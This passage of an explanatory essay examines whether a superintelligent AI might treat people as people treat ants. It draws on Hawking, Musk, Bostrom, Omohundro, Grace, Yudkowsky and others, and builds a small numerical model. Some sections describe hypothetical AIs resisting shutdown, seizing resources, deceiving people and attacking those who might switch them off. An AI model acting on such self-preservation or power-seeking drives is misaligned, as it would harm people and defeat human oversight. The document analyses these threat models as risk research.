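Harris worried that machines, conscious or not, might one day treat people with similar disregard. He said that such machines would be so much more competent than people that the slightest divergence between their goals and ours could destroy us. This repeats Hawking's contrast between malice and competence but makes a stronger claim, since Hawking said only that people would be in trouble if the goals were not aligned. The ant comparison cannot establish the stronger claim, because the conflict between an anthill and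 a new building on the same site is complete, not slight.

Harris may have got the ants from Tegmark, whom he had interviewed on his podcast by April 2016 (Harris, 2016, *The Multiverse & You (& You & You & You…)*). Both men's examples begin with someone on a sidewalk who has no wish to crush an ant. The resemblance is weak evidence, though, because most city people see ants on sidewalks and Hawking's answer had been public for months.

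Someone who steps over an ant is not strictly indifferent, because they give the ant enough weight to justify a longer stride. This changes the argument more than it might seem. Harris's audience would spare ants when that takes almost no effort, but would destroy them rather than give up a building. If machines were like this, people who watched them in everyday situations would see kindness, and might not find out how limited it was until something important was at stake.

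In his own TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark used the West African black rhino instead of ants. He said people drove it to extinction because they were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals, not because they were "evil rhinoceros haters". The example is more sobering than the flooded anthill because it really happened. But poachers killed rhinos largely for their horns, so the example is closer to Yudkowsky's atoms, where the victim's body contains something useful, than to the dam, where the victim is only in the way.

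### Musk's animals

Musk first compared people to pets. Around 2015 he said on a podcast that people would be "pet Labradors" at best, according to an interviewer who reminded him of the remark in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). At the Code Conference in California in June 2016, he said that even in the "benign scenario" machines would become so intelligent that people would be on the level of a pet, according to The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us to the role*. Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'* quotes him as saying there that he didn't love the idea of being a house cat.

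A house cat's owner feeds it and is probably fond of it, but also decides where it lives and whether it can go outside. When Musk compared people to cats, he was talking about status and control, and he assumed the machine would care about people. That is why he could call the scenario benign and still dislike it.

In Axios' interview *Elon Musk*, Musk used a gloomier animal comparison. He said that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into very small habitats, and that gorillas and chimpanzees now live in zoos or in jungles that are "sort of like big cages". He called this "one possible outcome for us". It is worse than the cat's situation but better than the ant's. The people who cleared the forests wanted the land, and probably few of them had anything against gorillas. They stopped before all the gorillas were gone, and other people now spend money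 to protect the ones that remain.

Musk's best-known ant comparison comes from *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Chris Paine's April 2018 documentary. As quoted by SmartCompany, Musk said that if an AI has a goal and humanity happens to be in the way, it will destroy humanity "as a matter of course ...". People who build a road over an anthill don't hate ants, he said, "we're just building a road, and so, goodbye anthill". His AI differs slightly from Hawking's engineer, who knows about the nest and floods it anyway, because an AI that acts "without even thinking about it" might not have checked whether anyone was in the way.

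Musk also used a much more hostile-sounding image in the film, an "immortal dictator". Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, reported this as a warning that anyone who develops a "godlike" superintelligence could become such a dictator. In SmartCompany's longer quotation, the dictator is the AI itself, which fits the word "immortal" better. Musk said that an evil human dictator will at least die one day, but an AI would live forever. An AI that rules people forever is a different danger from one that destroys them in passing, as a road crew destroys an anthill, because a dictator needs subjects and the crew has no use for ants.

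The journalist Kara Swisher interviewed Musk for a New York Times podcast in 2020, and a blogger, Tony, transcribed the exchange in *Elon Musk Podcast*. Swisher recalled Musk first telling her that AI would be too smart to hate people and would treat them like house cats. Later, at his office, he "switched it to anthills". In her summary, you don't kick over an anthill unless you're "kind of a jerk", but you just roll over it when you're making a highway. She didn't date the office meeting, so it isn't clear whether she heard about the anthill before the film's audience did.

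Swisher asked Musk for a metaphor for the state of AI in 2020, but he didn't give her one. He said he had only been pointing out that AI "does not need to hate us to destroy us", and added, "It's a risk not a prediction." In the film, two years earlier, he had said that an AI with people in its way *will* destroy them. He now made it clear that the anthill explains how a disaster could happen, not that it will. That distinction is easy to miss, as when Tony closed the post by remarking that with speculation about the future "it is rarely the whether but the when".

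### The curious machine

By 2026 Musk was running his own AI company, xAI, and was more optimistic about how a superintelligence would regard people. He explained his view early that year in a joint interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and another show, Cheeky Pint. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted long passages from the interview and argued with them in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026).

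Musk thought it foolish to expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, and said the most anyone could do was try to give it the right values. He argued that an AI with xAI's mission, to understand the universe, would want humanity to carry on. If you are curious about the universe, he said, one thing you try to understand is "where will humanity go?" He also thought people were more interesting than rocks, and more interesting than robots, which would all be the same.

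This reverses the anthill analogy. In 2018 the machine's goal had nothing to do with people, who happened to be in the way, whereas in 2026 its goal gives it a reason to keep them. Such a machine would be neither malicious nor indifferent, and if Musk could be confident of building one, the analogy of building a road over an anthill would no longer describe the danger well.

Mowshowitz doubted that curiosity would lead an AI to preserve humanity. He pointed out that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". People would also have to be more interesting than anything else a superintelligence could do with the same energy and matter, not just more interesting than a rock. If it found identical robots dull, it could make them different. And a machine that rearranged human life to be as interesting as possible might not make it pleasant to live.

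The example of ants supports his side. Many people find ants fascinating, and some biologists spend their careers studying them, but road builders still flatten anthills. A scientist who wants to study a species needs only some living colonies. A machine with that kind of curiosity might save only a sample of humanity. To save everyone, it would have to value each person, or at least value people more than anything it could put in their place, which goes well beyond curiosity.

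Musk returned to the idea later in the year in an interview with The Economist. He said that what mattered most for safety was that AI be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious, and that he thought such an AI would "foster humanity". He said no analogy or metaphor could convey how great the coming change would be, but he did compare people to chimpanzees. If the gap between AI and humans is far larger than the one between humans and chimpanzees, he said, it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge. When the interviewer brought up the comparison of people to pet Labradors, which had once alarmed Musk, he answered that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures".

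The interviewer also reminded Musk that a year earlier he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Musk didn't repeat the figure. He said that the risk was "not zero", that he couldn't stop the progress of AI even if he wanted to, and that his philosophy was now "let's enjoy the ride". His change of mood seems to come at least as much from feeling helpless as from any new argument about what goals machines will have.

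### The dam, the building and the road

Hawking, Harris and Musk all describe people who destroy ants without hating them, but they emphasize different things. Hawking focuses mostly on the good character of the person in charge. In his example, a decent person builds a green energy dam that is useful to other people but disastrous for the ants, which were not part of the plan. This version works well for people who think that harm must come from a villain or a fault. But because green energy is good by human standards, a reader might conclude that the danger comes from giving an AI a noble task. An AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, could do just as much harm.

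Harris is more interested in how the same person behaves on different days. His listeners would step over an ant on the way into the hall, but the hall stands on ground that builders cleared. He makes them notice that they have benefited from this kind of destruction without thinking about it. Of the three, his version is the most useful reply to someone who points out that today's AI systems are polite and helpful, because his pedestrian is considerate too.

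Musk's road is the shortest version and the easiest to remember. He doesn't mention the builder's character or the road's purpose, only that the anthill is in the way, which shows how little the ants have to do with their own destruction. His breezy "goodbye anthill" sounds like someone who doesn't care. But engineers can route a road around things that matter to them, such as a church or a protected wood, whereas a reservoir covers everything below the waterline. The road example therefore prompts readers to ask, more than the dam does, how much trouble the builder would take to spare what is in the way.

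The speakers also ask different things of their listeners. Hawking ends with a request to the students who will build AI, and Tegmark's version for Pogue ends with a request about design. Harris used the rest of his talk to urge people to take the problem more seriously. Musk's lines in the film give no advice and don't mention anyone designing the AI or choosing its goal. He was publicly calling for governments to regulate AI at the time, but a viewer who remembered only the anthill would not have known that anything could be done.

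## How could an AI destroy people without wishing them harm?

The dam, the building and the road show that people can destroy ants without hating them. Applying this to AI takes three assumptions about the machine, which the speakers mostly left unstated:

1. The AI is so capable that people can't stop it from carrying out its plans.
2. Its goal gives people's welfare no weight.
3. Pursuing the goal brings it into conflict with people over space, resources or freedom of action.

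If all three are true, the AI will harm people wherever its plans conflict with their welfare. The argument depends on all three. People could switch off a weak AI. A capable AI that cared enough about them would change its plans, and one whose plans never affected them would have no reason to harm them.

Caplan's doubt about how quickly AIs would surpass people concerns the first premise. The other two premises are about goals, and they depend on two claims that *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis.

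### Why a clever machine might not be kind

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He pictures a graph with intelligence and goals on axes at right angles, or "orthogonal", to each other, where nearly every point is a possible agent.

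A planner predicts where each course of action would lead, then picks the one that scores best by its goal. It would predict and compare in the same way if someone gave it a different goal. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. Making it more intelligent would make it better at counting sand, but wouldn't by itself give it any reason to care about the people on the beach.

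Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent being could still pursue a goal that many people feel it would recognize as pointless. He uses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Bostrom takes no view on whether this is irrational, but says the man could still plan brilliantly. He adds that even if some moral truths move anyone who fully understands them, an AI could be superb at planning and lack the abilities needed to understand them.

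Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A larger limitation is that the thesis is only about what is possible. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and he too argues only that superintelligent agents with more or less arbitrary goals can exist. Showing that people are likely to build such an agent requires a further argument. Bostrom offered one in 2012, when he wrote that a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. But that was before companies trained AI systems on enormous quantities of human writing, which gives them information about human values from the start.

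### Why a chess robot might resist its owner

In a March 2008 conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even chess machines could be dangerous (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009). A robot whose goal is to play chess cannot play once someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. It also has a reason to break into other machines, because more computing power would help it play better. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and energy, and an agent seeking them has no built-in reason to "care about who you hurt".

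Wanting to play chess is enough to make a robot act as if it were greedy or afraid of death, even if nobody programmed it to be. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, although members of his audiences had stood up red in the face and screamed.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the general form of the argument. Some things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Omohundro had called the tendency to pursue such things a "drive", but Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests an inner urge, since most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

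An AI with a modest goal may still take a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence could colonise much of the universe by launching one self-copying probe. Gathering resources would then take so little effort that even slightly useful ones would be worth collecting. He accepts that an AI without such technology, or with powerful rivals, might not find expansion worthwhile.

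Even an AI with good goals would want resources. Yudkowsky, as quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, points out that filling a galaxy with happy beings takes matter and energy, just as making paperclips does. But an AI that cared about people would have a reason not to take the resources they live on.

### Four routes to harm

An AI's plans could conflict with people's welfare in at least four ways. Three match images from the earlier warnings, but ants offer no good example of the fourth, in which people are a threat.

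| Route | Image | What the AI gains by harming people | Could people escape by moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Hawking's dam | Nothing | Yes, if they could get beyond the damage |
| Obstacle | Musk's road | The place they occupy | Yes, unless the project followed them |
| Raw material | Yudkowsky's atoms | Their matter or energy | Not if it wanted all it could get |
| Possible threat | None | Freedom from interference | Not while they could still interfere |

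An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would harm people the way a dam harms the ants whose nest it floods. The Earth would freeze, though the AI wanted only sunlight. A road crew, by contrast, has to deal with the nest itself, because it occupies ground they need.

An AI that gives people no weight might take the Earth for raw material even though the rest of the solar system has far more matter and energy. It can use both the sun and the Earth, so the larger supply elsewhere is no reason for it to leave people alone. Taking the Earth is worthwhile whenever it yields more than the AI uses up in taking it.

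People could also be a threat, even to a machine far stronger than they are, because they might try to switch it off. If they have built one superintelligence, they could build a second, with different goals and perhaps enough power to compete with the first. Bostrom writes in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". An AI that kills people to remove a threat is acting much as Skynet does in the film, but it is still indifferent in the strict sense, because it would lose interest in them if they could no longer affect its plans.

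### A small model

Some invented numbers can show how indifference differs from malice. Suppose an AI compares its best plan overall with its best plan that spares people. Let *c* be how much of its goal it gives up by choosing the sparing plan, *H* the loss people suffer if it doesn't, and *w* the weight it gives to their welfare. It harms them when

*c* > *w* × *H*.

If *c* = 100 and *H* = 1,000, an indifferent AI, with *w* = 0, compares 100 with 0 and harms people. An AI with *w* = 0.05 cares about people a little, but it counts their loss as only 50 and still harms them. With *w* = 0.2, it counts their loss as 200 and spares them. The dividing line is *w* = 0.1. A malicious AI has a negative weight, such as −0.1, because it counts people's loss as a gain.

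With *c* = 100, the indifferent AI and the malicious one do the same thing. They act differently when the indifferent AI loses nothing by sparing people (*c* = 0) or would lose something by harming them (*c* is negative).

| Weight *w* | Sparing people costs 100 | Sparing people costs nothing | Harming people costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (some care) | spares | spares | spares |
| 0.05 (slight care) | harms | spares | spares |
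| 0 (indifference) | harms | has no reason to harm | spares |
| −0.1 (malice) | harms | harms | harms |

The indifferent AI harms people only when sparing them would mean giving something up, whereas the malicious AI harms them even when it gains nothing else, and in this example would give up anything up to 100 to do so. The row for slight care fits Harris's pedestrian, who steps over an ant on the way to a building whose construction killed other ants.

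*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an AI will choose the way of acquiring resources that uses up the fewest, so an indifferent AI will spare people if that way happens to leave them unharmed. Whether sparing people would take few of a superintelligence's resources is a separate dispute, which belongs with the objections to the ant comparison.

The model is crude because it assumes that an AI would trade off everything it values against everything else. An AI might instead refuse to kill people no matter what it could gain, as many humans would.

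### What the victims would see

Unlike ants in the path of a dam, people would probably organise and resist, which changes the AI's calculation. Suppose an AI with *w* = 0.2 is sparing people even though this sets back its goals by 100. They become alarmed and prepare to shut it down, so leaving them alone would now set back its goals by 500. Their loss still counts for only 200, so the AI now attacks, even though it cares about them exactly as much as before.

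To the people it attacked, this would look like the war in *The Terminator*. The AI would deceive them, disable their weapons and perhaps hunt for survivors, since a few engineers in a bunker might build a rival. The victims would have little chance to learn its motive, but an observer who could see *c* could still tell indifference from malice, because a malicious AI would go on hurting people who could no longer affect its plans.

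Good behaviour would be just as hard to interpret. Bostrom describes an AI that wants digits of pi and cooperates with people because cooperation currently gets it more digits. He writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if destroying people ever became a way to get more.

According to a summary of Shulman's 2010 paper *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, an AI's decision to fight depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperation, compared with what it could win by successful aggression or lose by failing. Shulman suggests that if people can't make AIs reliably safe, they might make ones whose demands are easy to satisfy. This could work on an indifferent AI, which has no wish to fight for its own sake, but a malicious one would be much harder to appease because it wants people to suffer.

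### Knowing what people want

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine that predicts the world well enough to be dangerous will know exactly what its operators meant. They worry that it "won't care what we want, not that it won't know". They reject the picture of an indifferent AI as a stupid one, like a "runaway lawn mower", that keeps doing its job because it doesn't realise anyone would mind.

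In the model, ignorance is a mistake about *H*, while indifference means that *w* is zero. Suppose an AI with *w* = 0.2 wrongly thinks that people would lose only 100. It counts their loss as 20, which is less than the 100 it would lose by sparing them, so it harms them. If it learns that the true figure is 1,000, it counts their loss as 200 and spares them. An AI with *w* = 0 would harm them even if it knew the true figure, because it counts any loss to people as zero.

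The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that language models would misread instructions as badly as the AI in Russell's example, which has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test its drugs. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he says was far from the best, whether it would consider this method for the same goal. It replied that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand morality too well to make such a mistake.

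The answer is good evidence against the lawn mower comparison, because it shows that a machine can work out what people mean by "cure cancer" without a list of everything they forgot to rule out. It is much weaker evidence about what the machine would do if it had real laboratories and a real deadline, since an AI that knew people's wishes but gave them no weight could have written the same answer.

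### How likely is an indifferent AI?

Caplan agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not "automatically nice", but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is automatically nice, humans included. He thought the argument needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He was right about the logic, since the lack of any guarantee that *w* is high does not show that *w* is probably low.

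A reader called Swami replied that people have reasons to be nice which an AI might lack. Humans depend on one another, so those who cooperate do better, but a superintelligence that didn't need people would have no such reason to cooperate. The reply makes Caplan's comparison with humans less reassuring, although it doesn't show how probable an uncaring AI is.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski doubted that a superintelligence would have a simple goal. In an October 2016 talk, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence*, he said that complex minds probably have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what intelligence is. He thought a paperclip maximizer would be more likely to write poems about paperclips, or argue about them on Reddit, than to try to destroy the universe.

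MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that complicated planning doesn't require a complicated goal. A corporation can have thousands of employees and elaborate strategies, all to maximise its financial value. An AI that judged its options by the expected number of paperclips would build a factory instead of writing a poem, however good the case for the poem. This shows that an AI needn't turn out like Cegłowski's poet, but he had said only that it was likely to. A better reply, which MIRI makes more briefly, is that complex goals needn't be humane. An AI could love poetry, chess and gossip and still not care about people.

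Cegłowski also described a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who did nothing but lie around, smoke marijuana and play World of Warcraft. An AI might be just as unambitious, he suggested on Idle Words, and use its powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies. In response, MIRI agreed that humans aren't maximizers and that engineers may be able to build AIs that do limited tasks. But it expected companies to want systems that solve more problems faster, and it thought "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". If MIRI is right, engineers would have to deliberately design an AI to be as unambitious as the roommate.

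*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a more basic objection. It rejects the orthogonality thesis and calls the paperclip disaster highly unrealistic, arguing that intelligence and values can't be completely separate because perception, learning and reasoning evolved along with feelings that mark things as good or bad. Pain, for instance, warns of injury, and a bitter taste warns of poison. This may well be true of animals, but both feelings protect the animal itself, so a machine that needed such values to think might still have none that concerned people.

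### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad mainly criticizes the third premise. He points out that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him reach many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

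The bank example shows that the argument depends heavily on its second premise. A machine with several goals, including a fair amount of concern for people, could find power extremely useful and still leave people in charge. The example doesn't show that an indifferent AI would behave well, because such an AI has no concern for people to hold it back.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is the normal case. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for good. Each room contains several states the agent can reach, and every state, including shutdown, carries a reward. If shutdown is worth 3 points and no other state is worth more than 2, the agent will shut down. If the 3 points are swapped with the reward of a state in the right-hand room,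 the agent will go there instead. Because the rooms contain more states than shutdown does, more of these swaps favour entering a room, and in this sense "most" reward functions favour staying on.

Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting, most agents should now choose Dreamland. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AIs safe. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, then counting states is not much help in predicting what agents will do. A real AI also has the goals its training gave it, whatever the result of the swaps.

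Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He argues that if an agent maximises how well it expects to do by its own goals, and nobody knows what those goals are, it is more likely than not to prefer certain kinds of power. But no single measure of power predicts its choice in every situation. An agent that would be happy with almost any outcome prefers power that protects it against the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please prefers power that improves its chance of the few good ones.

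Tarsney finds the prediction much stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, enough to bring about nearly any outcome it liked. Most agents would find that tempting unless they were already doing very well or trying meant giving up a great deal. In a world with many powerful rivals, the usefulness of power might be a rather poor guide to what an agent would do. So the first premise bears on whether the AI would try to take power as well as on whether people could stop it.

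One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as would probably happen between people and an AI that wanted the land they live on.

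### Machines that need people

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object to how the debate pictures AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that many compared machines with humans as rivals. A considerable number tied the loss of control to consciousness or sentience, often without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Almost none discussed the chips, data centres, money and politics that AI depends on. The papers treated AI as an agent that stood alone and kept growing more capable.

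Like the example of the heat-seeking missile, the argument from indifference doesn't depend on a machine that feels anything, so the complaint about consciousness doesn't weaken it. A paper in which the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious is closer to the Terminator picture than to Hawking's example of the dam.

Their point about material conditions is harder to dismiss. An AI runs on hardware that people manufacture, power and repair. As long as it depends on them, killing them would wreck its plans, and in the model even a machine with *w* = 0 would spare the people it needed. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology was supposed to end this dependence in about a week. Someone who expects that to take decades can accept everything Bostrom says about goals and still think people would have time to notice what kind of machine they had built.

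## Are people and ants a good model for AI and people?

An AI that runs on machines people maintain has a reason to keep those people alive. Builders of dams and roads have no such reason to keep ants alive, yet ants live on every continent except Antarctica, in lawns, under pavements and in kitchens. Someone told that a superintelligence may treat people as people treat ants could fairly reply that ants seem to survive that treatment.

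### Why there are still ants

Builders flatten the ant nests in their way but leave the rest alone, and nobody plans to rid the planet of ants. If human indifference has left ants with so much of the world's soil, an AI indifferent to people might leave them with something too.

Ants survive alongside people largely because both need oxygen, liquid water, mild temperatures and plants. When people protect these for themselves, they also protect ants without meaning to. A machine needs none of them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects that if AIs seized power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably from a by-product of industrial growth, such as the oceans boiling.

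Ants are also small enough to live on land that people leave unused. A strip of grass beside a motorway can hold several colonies, while people need much more space for farms, reservoirs and power stations.

Other animals survive alongside people partly because people can't yet make use of everything. Soares says in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people haven't taken all the cows apart for spare parts because nobody can yet reassemble the parts into something more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow meat, he thinks the number of cows might fall as sharply as the number of horses did after the car arrived. The horses that are no longer needed for work are still around because some people like horses.

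A superintelligence might find a use for every square metre of ground. Soares guesses, from memory, that burning the living things on one square metre would yield about ten times the energy that sunlight supplies to it in a day. The gain would be small and available only once, but Soares thinks a machine might still want the fuel to help its probes get to a few more distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach.

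The survival of ants is therefore good evidence about what people need and can currently do, but poor evidence that indifference is safe. It also obscures the losses, since ants as a whole can prosper while every nest on a building site dies. Humanity would likewise survive if a superintelligence killed billions of people and left the rest a few valleys.

### A million ants for five dollars a day

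Some people hope that a superintelligence would trade with humanity instead of pushing it aside. The usual reply is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, asked why not.

The retort seems to assume that ants have nothing people want, and that if they did, people could take it. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this confuses trade with swapping objects. Ants could offer services, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carrying glue into cracks, chasing other insects off crops, or leaving the kitchen when asked. People can't get most of these by force, because killing the ants would only get them dirt and a little food.

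Grace then estimates what the work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar costs around $3, which she raises to $5 because foraging ants usually collect more than they eat. She bases their output on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony clears a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs that fall on a small cafeteria's floor in a day probably weigh less than a bread roll, which is about 50 grams. So a colony could keep the floor clean for roughly $5 a day, whereas light cleaning by a person in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

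The ants' price of $5 is for a day and the cleaner's $35 is for an hour, so the gap is smaller than it looks for a short job. $5 buys a little under nine minutes of a cleaner's time, and the ants are cheaper only if the floor takes longer than that. But Grace chose the cafeteria as a job in which ants have little advantage, and they would have a much larger one inside a blocked pipe.

She concludes that people don't hire ants because they can't communicate with them, either to give instructions or to promise payment. Language may not be the only barrier, since an ant may also lack the necessary concepts and may not remember a promise it made five minutes ago. But even a little communication would help. If people could offer the ants in a house a plate of honey in the garden for leaving at once, both sides would gain and nobody would need poison.

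People don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them, and this reason won't apply to AI systems, which can talk to people. Someone might object that a superintelligence would find human concepts as crude as people find ants' concepts. Grace replies that traders don't need to share all their concepts, and that being able to say "go over there and we won't kill you" would already achieve a lot.

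Grace accepts that the comparison holds in part. Ants can do many things that people can't, but AI may eventually be better than people at everything. That could happen some time after AI becomes powerful, so people might keep a range of odd jobs for a while. Grace also considers the argument that a creature nobody can communicate with is useless, so ants still show how the powerful treat the useless. She finds this roughly right, but points out that even an unskilled creature can save everyone trouble by moving aside if it understands the request.

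### When taking pays better than trading

Nobody can force ants to work either, because an ant can't understand a threat any better than an offer. People understand both, so a common language makes trade possible but doesn't make it the stronger side's best choice. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved and still paid them no wages.

People don't bargain much even with animals that partly understand them. A shepherd feeds a sheepdog, but the dog has no say in the terms, and shepherds who want dogs with different habits breed them. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to go further. He argues that once it could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner, it would do that instead of trading with them, and he doubts that humans are the best possible trading partners.

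Some optimists appeal to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates the law with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
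|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each by trading | 25 | 45 |

When they trade, Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five, even though Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's fields. Suppose the fields would save Freedonia three hours and conquering them would take one. Freedonia then gains two hours by conquest and only one by trade, so Ricardo's arithmetic doesn't show that it should trade. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas, where the labour of the people living on the land wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land.

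The arithmetic also depends on the workers staying alive. Yudkowsky points out that when cars replaced horses, owners could still send horses to the glue factory, because a horse's work doesn't always pay for its hay. Comparative advantage means that the weaker side has something useful to offer, but not that it will earn enough to eat. Grace's ants would easily earn enough, since a million of them live on $5 a day. People would earn enough only if they could produce more with their land and sunlight than a superintelligence could, which Yudkowsky thinks would be rather odd.

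Grace and Yudkowsky can both be right, because they address different mistakes. Grace shows that trading with people can be worthwhile even for someone with great power over them, while Yudkowsky shows that the possibility of trade doesn't guarantee anyone's survival. If both are right, people's safety would depend on how useful they remained and how easily a machine could replace them.

### Who would be next?

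Guive Assadi thinks AIs might leave people's property alone even after human work had become worthless. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last revised in January 2026, he proposes letting AIs earn wages and own things, so that they would have something to lose if the legal system collapsed.

Assadi's example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money, and they would win any war over it. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing. He points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. Industrial output fell by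 80 per cent, he says in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, podcast episode, February 2026). Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, so the seizures can't account for all of the fall.

In the interview Assadi imagines an economy run by weak, medium and strong AIs. If the strong ones robbed humans for being useless, the weak ones would notice, because they would expect later models to make them useless too. This would give them a selfish reason to defend the property of those who no longer work. Even an AI that gave people's welfare no weight could follow this reasoning.

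Assadi suggests comparing humanity to a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man might not understand Amazon's corporate structure after ten years of lessons, but Amazon doesn't seize his business. Assadi's explanation is that both grew up under the same system of property. Ants belong to no legal system, so this argument directly answers the ant comparison.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib make a related proposal in their law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They use game theory to argue that under present law, people and AIs would each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They say that giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue would let the two sides build up small, repeated deals instead. According to Assadi, their proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour, while his own doesn't and so could still protect people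 who had nothing left to sell.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, doubted that the weak AIs would see themselves in the humans. He thought they might instead distinguish between those who do some useful work and those who do none. He also pointed out that people could spare pigs to set a good example for the AIs that may one day have power over people, but hardly anyone does. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will certainly know that more capable AIs are coming.

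American history supports his argument less than the Alaskan example suggests. Settlers took land from Native Americans for generations without losing confidence in their own title deeds. Assadi replies that removing the Cherokees harmed the United States, because it made other tribes distrust American promises and worsened the wars that followed. That harm was real, but far smaller than the economic collapse that is supposed to deter AIs. The settlers could rob one group and still trust one another because everyone could see who belonged to which group, and humans and AIs would be at least as easy to tell apart.

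Assadi says when his argument would fail. A single AI that overtook everyone else would have no other AIs to reassure, and AIs that could coordinate perfectly wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. His worst historical case is Tasmania, where British settlers met a people with far simpler technology and no central authority to negotiate with. The settlers killed many of them in a short war and sent most of the survivors to a penal colony. He thinks AIs would be more likely to act like this if they arrived suddenly as a separate society, but he puts the chance of the kind of runaway software improvement that could cause this at only 5 to 10 per cent.

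The ice cream man will do little to reassure someone who expects a much faster change. People must survive for anyone to respect their property rights. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay about who will own what after superintelligence, calls human existence brittle and property rights "an even more fragile layer on top of that".

### The price of leaving a gap

A superintelligence might also spare people because it would cost so little. From the Sun, the Earth looks like a tiny disc, with a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres at a distance *d* of about 150 million. The share of the Sun's light that falls on it is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at that distance:

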